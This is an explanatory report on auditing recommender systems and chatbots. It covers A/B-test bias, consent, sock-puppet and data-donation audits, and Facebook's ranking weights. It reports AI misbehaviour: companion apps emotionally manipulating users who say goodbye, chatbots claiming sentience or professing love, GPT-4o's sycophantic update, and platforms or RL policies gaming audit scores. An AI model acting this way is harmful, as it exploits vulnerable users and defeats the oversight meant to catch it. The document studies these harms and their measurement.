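On social media, what happens to people in one group of an experiment often affects people in the other. For example, someone in the treatment group who becomes angrier may post angrier messages to friends in the control group. A simple comparison of the groups assumes there are no such effects. Stray and colleagues accept that their experiment couldn't measure them, or measure how politicians and journalists would change their posts if a whole platform adopted a new ranking. They expect both to increase the benefits, but the harms of a ranking could spread in the same ways.

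A learning system adds another link between the groups, because it usually trains on data from both. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and Peng, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. Suppose a new policy explores more at night, and its data show that sad songs keep people awake. Those data go into a shared model, so the old policy starts to recommend sad songs too. Late-night use rises by ten minutes in the treatment group and by eight in the control group. The experiment shows an effect of two minutes, although the new policy has added ten.

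Shared data is also one reason a small trial includes so little of a policy's own feedback loop. If 1 per cent of users get the new policy, 99 per cent of its training data may come from users of the old one.

Brennan and colleagues found evidence of symbiosis bias in a large test on a global recommender, and they simulated three ways to reduce it. Experimenters can assign clusters of similar users together, train each algorithm only on data from its own users, or divide both the users and the catalogue between the algorithms. Each design reduced the bias somewhat but had drawbacks. Separate training, for instance, leaves each algorithm with less data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), which studies the same bias in tests of bandits, notes that running the two groups in complete isolation is often infeasible.

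Separate training is useful for finding harms because it shows what a policy learns from its own effects. But a policy with few users learns slowly, so the company would have to enrol more people to see what the policy eventually does. If the policy is harmful, more people would be hurt.

In the sleep-reminder experiment, the shared ranker could have applied what it learned from the treatment group to the control group. Luo and colleagues argue that this would have narrowed the difference between the groups and made their estimates too low. They also think this leakage was limited, because only 10 per cent of users were in the treatment group and each user's feed depends mainly on that user's own history. If they are right, leakage cannot explain why the effect was so large.

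Learning can bias later experiments too. Three weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 6 per cent higher in the treatment group. A team that reused the same groups for a new test would have started with that difference and might have attributed it to its own change. Drawing new random groups avoids this error because it spreads people from the old treatment group across both new groups.

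Browser extensions do not prevent this kind of contamination. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, X's ranker presumably kept learning from what participants clicked instead, so the extension was reranking a feed that was changing in response to the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

### Consent

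The best-known dispute over consent concerns the Facebook study that altered people's News Feeds to see whether emotions spread. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some positive posts out of some users' feeds and some negative posts out of others'. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

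Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where the academic researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published a statement of concern that participants might not have given proper consent or had a chance to opt out.

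The study's researchers could not tell whether a few people who were already depressed had become much worse. They measured only the words in people's posts, and the tiny effect that defenders of the study could cite was an average.

Hancock later helped to run the reranking experiment on X, in which every participant gave informed consent. Gauthier and colleagues also obtained consent and ethical approval, as did Stray and colleagues. Requiring consent protects participants but makes the sample less typical of users. A survey company contacted 13,265 people for the study of X's two feeds, of whom 3,434 did not use X enough to qualify and 4,965 finished. People who would refuse to install an extension, or are too unwell to answer surveys, are missing from the results.

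Luo and colleagues describe no consent procedure for the sleep-reminder campaign. The treatment group was 10 per cent of users, which would have included about 40 million of the platform's daily users. Few people would expect a company to ask permission before showing them a bedtime reminder, and a review board would probably have considered the campaign harmless. A rule to stop the test if late-night use rose would have protected people better than a consent form describing the risks known at the time.

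Consent normally includes the right to withdraw, which is harder to honour when the system has learned from the person. The platform stopped boosting the clips on 6 May, but late-night use stayed higher for at least eight weeks. If the ranker's learning caused this, the platform would have to remove a person's responses from the training data and restore the ranker's earlier estimate of their tastes to let them leave the experiment.

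## Audits by outsiders

Companies can experiment on millions of users, but they choose which harms to look for and which results to publish. Outside auditors usually can't see a service's ranking formula, so they either test the service with behaviour they control or collect what it shows to real people, then infer how it works. This rarely tells them whether the system uses RL. Twitter's feed in 2023 was an adaptive ranker that predicted ten kinds of engagement, but outsiders know much less about how TikTok's feed or a companion chatbot learns.

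### Sock-puppet accounts

A *sock puppet* is an artificial account that a program operates. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, describes the usual procedure. Auditors start with a question, such as whether skipping gambling videos stops them appearing. They write a script that fixes what each account searches for, watches and skips, then run the accounts and count what appears in their feeds. If two accounts differ in only one factor, a consistent difference between their feeds is evidence of that factor's effect.

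*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic. Its test accounts each searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 videos on TikTok's main feed, watching only those on the topic. Betting made up 44.5 per cent of the betting account's feed, compared with 1.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything.

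The researchers then cloned these accounts. They had recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers about each video, and they sent the same messages from new accounts to give the clones the same viewing history. Because the clones shared a history, the researchers could treat them differently, like the groups in an experiment. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed "Not Interested". The button works, but users can reach it only through the share menu or by a long press on the video.

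In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their clones kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the returning account got significantly more videos on the topic. Among accounts that had skipped videos, relapses occurred in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five betting runs. Among accounts that had pressed the button, they occurred in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

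These relapses are hard to interpret, because any feed that lets people change their minds must respond when someone starts watching cooking videos again. To show that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations, the researchers would have needed to compare these accounts with new ones watching the topic for the first time. For someone trying to give up gambling, the practical problem is the same whether or not the old interest had an effect.

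*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) also lacks a comparison, which weakens part of the study. The researchers ran 30 TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". Some accounts then watched mental-health videos for longer than other videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for the same few seconds. Mental health took up about 45 per cent of the feed for accounts that watched longer, 11 to 13 per cent for those that skipped, and 16 to 20 per cent for the rest. Searching for help brought more supportive videos to accounts that kept watching, but potentially harmful ones, including some about suicide and self-harm, continued to appear.

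Jamie and colleagues infer that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations, even for accounts that avoid the topic. But every account made such a search, so the study doesn't show how many of these videos TikTok would have recommended without one. The accounts that skipped videos also watched about seven seconds of each while the software classified it, and TikTok may have treated that as mild interest. The classifier was only moderately accurate at identifying harmful videos. Its errors probably affected all the groups in similar ways, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the percentages.

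Sock-puppet audits assume that a service treats a scripted account as it would treat a person's. When Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated older audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), they found reasons to doubt this. One older audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but the repeat found that watch time did. The researchers then asked TikTok for the data it held on their artificial accounts, and concluded that the recommender may have ignored those accounts' likes and follows in some tests. They also found that choosing a different measure of personalisation could completely change the findings. An audit result is therefore evidence about one version of a service under one script, and may be out of date within a year or two.

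Sock-puppet audits are also limited in finding harms that come from RL, because a script has no preferences for the policy to change. Suppose a policy has learned from real users that showing divisive posts early in a session leads to more clicks later. It may show those posts to a sock puppet too, so the auditor could spot the pattern, but the sock puppet will not become more partisan. Most audits are also short. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) followed its accounts for 15 days, which is long for this method but still a short time for a habit to form.

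Sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that pose as users, work well for testing a specific suspicion but rarely uncover a harm nobody suspected. An auditor who uses them to count betting videos will not notice that individually harmless clips, shown in a certain order, keep insomniacs awake, because that effect occurs in people and the auditor is observing only scripted accounts.

### Does the algorithm or the user drive exposure?

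Audits of political videos on YouTube have reached different conclusions from studies of real users. When auditors' accounts blindly followed recommendations, they got ideologically biased videos, which suggested that the recommender was partly responsible. Studies that tracked real people for months suggested that the users were responsible, because their viewing of radical videos did not increase on average and those who watched such videos also sought similar material on other sites.

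*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains that neither viewing records nor scripted accounts can settle how much the recommender affects what people watch. Viewing records contain only what people clicked on, so researchers can't see what else YouTube offered them. Scripted accounts let researchers see what YouTube offers, but they can't show whether a real person with the same history would have chosen something more extreme.

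Their *counterfactual bots* combine the two methods. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top recommendation beside the current video, another took a random one from the same list, and the third took a random one from the homepage.

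On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Within 30 videos, far-right content had almost disappeared from the sidebar recommendations, but it stayed on the homepage for longer.

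Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, but their comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They compare a person who chooses what to watch with an account that accepts whatever YouTube offers. How far YouTube is to blame also depends on what the person would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The real histories came from people who had used the recommender, perhaps for years, and it may have helped form the tastes that the researchers count as the users' own. Gauthier and colleagues similarly suggest that X's algorithm influenced whom people follow.

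The findings are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. A recommender can offer biased videos that are still milder than those a committed partisan would pick. It can also make what people watch this week more moderate after changing what they like over several years. YouTube also substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, so an audit from before then could have been right at the time.

### Browser extensions that compare rankings

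The browser extensions in the experiments on political feeds changed what people saw. An extension can also record a feed without changing it, so that auditors can compare the company's ranking with another ranking of posts available to the same person.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen, and at the same time collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which ranking each came from.

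The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17). Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's selections slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political selections lower (by 0.18). Both sets of tweets reflected whom participants followed, so that cannot fully explain the differences.

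The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards opponents. A company that replaced engagement with stated preferences might reduce anger but also leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. However, each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, and a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from opponents.

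These results appear to conflict with experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties. But Milli and colleagues asked how people felt just after reading each tweet, whereas the other experiments measured general attitudes weeks or months later, when irritation with a tweet may have faded. The chronological feed may also reflect the algorithm's influence on whom people follow and what others post.

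Auditors are more likely to find unexpected effects when they use a browser extension to collect real people's feeds and ask those people about them. Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers felt happier and also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers could detect only the reactions they asked about in their survey. Ali (2021) proposes a more open method in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias and Harm in Personalized Advertising*, in which an extension collects the adverts people see and researchers ask them which ones seem predatory or likely to harm them. That could reveal kinds of harmful advert that no auditor had listed, though people may not recognise an advert that exploits them.

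### Data donation

In a data-donation study, people ask a service for a copy of their own records and pass it to researchers. The records cover real behaviour over months, including phone use, which most browser extensions miss.

Mosnar and colleagues summarise two such studies of TikTok. One found that people did not finish most videos and that they liked a growing share of recommendations over time. The other combined donated records with sock puppets and estimated that TikTok personalised 30 to 50 per cent of videos to the user's interests. Neither result shows harm. A rising share of likes could mean that the feed got better at finding what people enjoy or that it changed what they enjoy. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that earlier work had not linked changes in users over time to the recommendations they received.

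People can also donate their conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The researchers labelled messages by content, then estimated how many messages followed each kind, adjusting for the message's position in the conversation. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also lasted longer when the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

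A company that trained a chatbot to prolong conversations might therefore produce one that declares its love. But the logs do not show that romantic messages made people talk for longer. People who are lonely or already attached to the chatbot may both invite such messages and have longer conversations. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random, which would be hard to justify with vulnerable people.

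Donated records are the most promising of these sources for finding unanticipated harms, because they contain things that nobody thought to ask about. A researcher reading the logs for signs of flattery may come across a user who has stopped taking medication. The method relies on donors resembling other users in the relevant ways, and they often won't. Some people may keep their records private out of shame, and those who have been badly hurt may be unable to take part.

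### Platform data and the stages of a recommender

Some companies let outside researchers request data through an *API*, an interface for other software. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used YouTube's API to look up details of the videos in their study. Mosnar and colleagues point out that this access helps researchers study what is on a platform but does not reveal how its algorithm behaves. For that, researchers need records of what each user saw, and preferably of which version the company assigned each user to. Luo and colleagues had such records for the sleep-reminder campaign, and could detect a rise in late-night use that sock puppets would not have shown.

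Records on this scale can reveal rare harms if they include the right outcome. A log of viewing times can show that some people now stay up until dawn, but not that they have lost their jobs. Researchers must also trust the company to supply complete records, and may have to say in advance what they want to study, which makes it harder to look for something unexpected. (European law gives some researchers a right to request data.)

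The deepest access would let auditors rerun the recommender with parts of it switched off, which could help them find out whether a particular component caused a harmful recommendation. Large recommenders work in stages. Several components, such as YouTube's RL policy, each select candidate items, another step merges the candidates into a shortlist, and a final model ranks them.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *FunnelAudit* why the obvious test of a component, switching it off to see whether the recommendation changes, often fails. They built a film recommender with nine components that nominated films, and asked why it had left *Mary Poppins* out of one user's top ten. Seven components had nominated the film, but the final model ranked it 15th. Switching off an eighth component, which had not nominated it, made no difference.

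Li and colleagues then looked for other components they could switch off while *Mary Poppins* stayed out of the top ten. With three of these off, switching off the eighth component moved the film up to sixth place. That component had been supporting rival films, but the overlap between components had hidden its effect. The researchers count a component as responsible if it becomes decisive after some set of changes that leave the original outcome the same. The fewer changes this takes, the greater the component's responsibility. They rerun every later stage after each change, because removing one component changes the shortlist that the final model receives.

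Of 258,809 cases from three public datasets, between 4 and 16 per cent had at least one responsible component, depending on the dataset and how the system merged nominations. Switching off one component at a time found only 0.36 to 7.45 per cent of the case-component pairs in which the component was responsible. A company that switches off its RL policy and still sees the same harmful video could therefore be wrong to conclude that the policy was not responsible.

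This method explains a harm that somebody has already found. "Responsible" here means causally involved, not blameworthy. The full search also grows quickly, because nine components that can each be on or off give 512 versions of the system, and each extra component doubles the number. Li and colleagues tested systems they had built themselves and do not claim that the full search would be practical at the scale of a commercial platform.

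### What companion chatbots do when people say goodbye

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user. After four exchanges it said it was leaving, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. The audit covered 200 replies from each app.

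The share of replies judged manipulative was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

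De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the polite farewell did. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to go.

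Spending an extra minute with a chatbot is a small harm, and the participants were paid and had only just started using it. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to stop using the app. A system that maximises the length of each conversation could therefore learn to use these tactics, while one that maximises 30-day retention might learn to avoid them.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of these apps learned the tactics through RL. Developers may have instructed the chatbots to keep people talking, or the underlying language models may have learned the tactics from fiction, in which characters often protest when someone leaves. The replies came after four exchanges in new conversations, so the apps had little chance to adapt to the individual. To test whether training on user feedback is responsible, auditors would need to compare versions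 of the same app from before and after that training.

The audit's designers decided in advance to examine goodbyes, but they worked out their six categories of manipulation by reading the replies. Auditors who study a whole conversation have more to read and interpret. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated people with different personalities to talk to Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Curiosity was the main emotion in about 40 per cent of Replika's responses and caring in another 21 per cent, while annoyance and remorse each appeared in fewer than 1 per cent.

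Studies disagree about whether asking users so many questions is harmful. Users quoted in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describe companions that end every turn with another question, which the paper calls "endless coaxing". One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, and it responded by asking for more details. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, treats follow-up questions as protective because they can help distressed people think a problem through instead of brooding on it. It criticises GPT-4.1 for asking fewer of them over four weeks. An auditor who only counted questions could reach either verdict, and would learn more by finding out how people felt the next day or whether they had talked to anyone else.

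### Choosing what to measure

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, describe how to turn a concern about a recommender into a measurement. The auditor specifies what to change, what outcome to observe, and how to reduce that outcome to a number. To measure users' control over their feeds, for example, the auditor changes how a user responds and observes what the system recommends next.

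One of their measures is *future reachability*. For an item j and a horizon of k steps, it is

max over f₁, …, fₖ of P(the system recommends j at step t + k)

Each f is a rule for how the user rates whatever the system recommends at that step. The formula therefore gives the highest probability of being shown item j that the user could achieve by rating items differently from now on. *Past reachability* measures what the system would recommend today if the user had rated the same past items differently. A third measure, *stability*, is how little another person's ratings can change this user's recommendations.

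The two kinds of reachability help separate the user's influence from the system's. Suppose someone's feed contains only cat videos. If rating those videos poorly last month would have produced a varied feed, the narrowness partly reflects the user's own choices. If the user now starts watching dog videos and the feed still contains only cats, the system is limiting their control.

Sharma and colleagues tested these measures on recommenders trained on a million film ratings. Users had more reach with five steps than with one, but other people could also disrupt their recommendations more. The findings on randomness are harder to use because users gained more reach in the experiments when recommendations were less random, but the paper's conclusion states the opposite.

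High reachability is weak evidence that people have control in practice. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021), which developed an earlier version of the measure, acknowledges that the measure allows for users who know exactly how the system works and respond perfectly. Reachability is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, TikTok's "Not Interested" button can make a topic reachable or avoidable in theory, but it is little help to users who never find it.

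These measures start from a concern that someone has already identified. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) propose starting audits from risk scenarios, which describe how a service could harm particular people. They tried out the process in workshops. For the video app, one scenario might be that teenagers who open the app after midnight get clips that keep them awake before school. From this, auditors can work out whom to study, which part of the service to examine and what evidence to collect, such as viewing after midnight on school nights. After the company changes the feed, auditors can repeat the test to see whether the change helped.

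Writing scenarios can uncover a harm that the company overlooked, if one of the participants thinks of it. A teacher may know that teenagers are falling asleep in class, but an engineer studying average watch time would not. A scenario also narrows the search, so auditors who test only for lost sleep may miss a change in what the teenagers believe.

### When the audit score becomes a target

Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat numerical safety measures as evidence of compliance, which gives companies a reason to improve the numbers even if their services become no safer. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way they could do this. A platform can often present the same harmful post in several versions, with different wording, captions or thumbnails. If the auditor's software gives some versions lower harm scores than others,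 the platform can show those versions.

Suppose the software scores each item from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and the audit score is the average over everything the platform shows. The auditor sets an *audit budget* of 0.20, the highest average it will accept. A harmful post scores 0.95 in its original wording and 0.15 when reworded. A platform that shows only the reworded post scores 0.15 and passes, although everything it shows is harmful.

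Burnat and Davidson propose grouping versions that mean the same thing and giving every version the highest score in its group. The reworded post then also scores 0.95, so rewording no longer helps. They prove that this is the smallest increase in the scores that gives all versions in a group the same score without lowering any of them.

The remedy also lets auditors calculate a ceiling on harm. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful, and suppose every harmful item scores at least s. Harmful items then contribute at least s × H to the audit score. If that score is no higher than 0.20,

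s × H ≤ 0.20, so H ≤ 0.20 / s

In Burnat and Davidson's example, every harmful group scores at least 0.85 after the correction, so harmful items make up at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 23.5 per cent of recommendations. Without the correction, the lowest-scoring harmful version scores 0.10. The upper limit is then 0.20 / 0.10 = 200 per cent, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

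The researchers also simulated a platform that chooses whatever benefits it most while staying within the budget of 0.20. All of its recommendations were harmful with the original scores, compared with 7.4 per cent with the corrected scores. The researchers invented the items, the scores and the benefits to the platform, so the tests show that gaming can defeat an audit, but not that any company has done it or that the remedy would work on a real service.

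On a real service, auditors would have to decide which versions mean the same thing, and a platform could exploit their mistakes. If the auditors wrongly label one harmful version as harmless, the platform can show that version as often as it likes. A low average error rate doesn't prevent this, because the platform can show some versions more often than others. The ceiling also fails for kinds of harm that the software barely detects. For example, if every version of a harmful post scores only 0.05, the ceiling is 4.

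A platform can game an audit without anyone there intending to. If engineers keep the ranker with the most watch time among those that pass the audit, they will tend to choose one that shows engaging harmful videos the auditor's software misses. An RL policy penalised for a high audit score could learn to show the same videos by trial and error.

Grouping versions also doesn't address harms the audit doesn't cover. If an audit scores only gambling and self-harm videos, otherwise harmless clips that keep insomniacs awake get a score of 0. A platform under pressure to lower its score could end up showing more of them.

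## What companies record about their own systems

Outside auditors have to infer what a feed's ranking is built to increase, but the company's engineers can look it up. The company's records may also show which other targets staff considered, what they expected to happen, how long-run measures changed and who objected. These records are often the only way to find out whether anyone predicted a harm.

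Few such records become public. One exception is the Facebook Papers, which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released 37 of the documents, mostly about ranking, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. These documents include surveys of a holdout group, proposals for changing the ranking formula, and an employee's complaint about losing a tool that explained why a post ranked where it did.

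In a May 2018 presentation, a Facebook employee described a harm that an outsider counting hostile posts would not have looked for. People used Facebook less wherever the company switched ranking off, but the employee argued that ranking had also changed what it meant to add a friend. A good algorithm hides posts from friends whose interests you don't share, so you can add people without seeing more posts that don't interest you. According to the employee, people then collect friends they hardly care about and share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

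A whistleblower selected the Papers, and journalists then chose from that selection. Staff at a large company raise many worries, and those that come to nothing are unlikely to be leaked. The documents are therefore good evidence of what particular people knew and when, but not of how often internal warnings prove right.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook, and continued to post less about their own lives. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that internal memos and training videos gave a second reason for the change,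 the fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

The company built the first version of the new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff chose its weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how many further posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write. The weight on a comment therefore partly reflected how much more people would post after receiving one, not only how much it meant to them.

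A like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment of about five words was long enough to count as significant. (For replies to event invitations, Metz gives 15 points and Hagey and Horwitz give 30.) The company multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Ten short comments from strangers were thus worth 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes at full weight, whether the comments were insults or condolences.

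The first results pleased the company. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz, citing a 2019 research note, reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. The two figures may measure different things.

Other findings were worse. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. In November, a researcher found that links to the publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained to Facebook that autumn that divisive posts were going viral while articles on animals and self-care struggled. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers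 reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. But parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and the researcher's click data fit them.

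Before the launch, Facebook tested the new target three times on a subset of users. Such small trials could hardly have revealed the problem, because publishers and political parties adapt only after the full release.

Changes to the ranking formula provide better evidence of cause than complaints do. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* revealed that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as worth five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that one employee had asked whether the weighting would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, and that in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points, and then planned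 to cut it to zero from about October 2020. When it did, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before (Nieman Lab, 2021).

A second proposed fix met more resistance. The formula boosted posts likely to gather comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other posts. After briefing Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to a test but that the company wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", MSI being the measure that had caused the problem.

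Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is true, but he did not address the internal researchers' narrower claim that the formula rewarded hostile posts.

The records don't show that the people who set the weights expected this harm, so it may well have been unanticipated in January 2018. But it was foreseeable, since an employee raised it. The company knew about the harm by 2019 and accepted it for as long as it kept the weights after that.

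### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by RL, using several reward signals. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

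OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how a modest change can tip the balance. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w

This simplifies to w > 1/3. The model learns to be honest about the plan at a weight of 0.3 and to praise it at 0.35.

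The update passed most of its tests, and offline evaluations of subjects such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

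*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the best few on some users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and felt that it did too much to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

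Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing, though some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the flattery. If the employees are right, people inside the company anticipated the harm, though perhaps not those who had chosen the reward signals. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users in the trial liked it.

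The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

An A/B test that measures whether people like an answer is a poor test for flattery, because people like being flattered. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may not be enough, because HH also won on daily return visits. Two of the company's proxies therefore wrongly favoured HH, and an RL policy that maximised return visits might have learned to flatter too.

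HH was public for only a few days, which limits the harm it could have done. But OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalised and three died. Nobody can attribute all of these cases to HH, and a collection of cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

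OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process, and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from new tests on emotional reliance and mental health.

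### How far each system was RL, and how far it was personalised

Facebook's feed was highly personalised but, as described, it was an adaptive ranker. Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. Predicting the responses of people further along a chain of reshares took more users into account, but did not make the ranker plan a sequence of posts. Staff, rather than the ranker, took the longer term into account by revising the weights in light of daily use.

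GPT-4o was the reverse, trained with RL in the strict sense but barely personalised. OpenAI trained the model before release and scored single answers, so the process it describes did not optimise the model's behaviour towards any one user over time. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT with the same default personality. Memory and custom instructions adapted it somewhat to individuals, and OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

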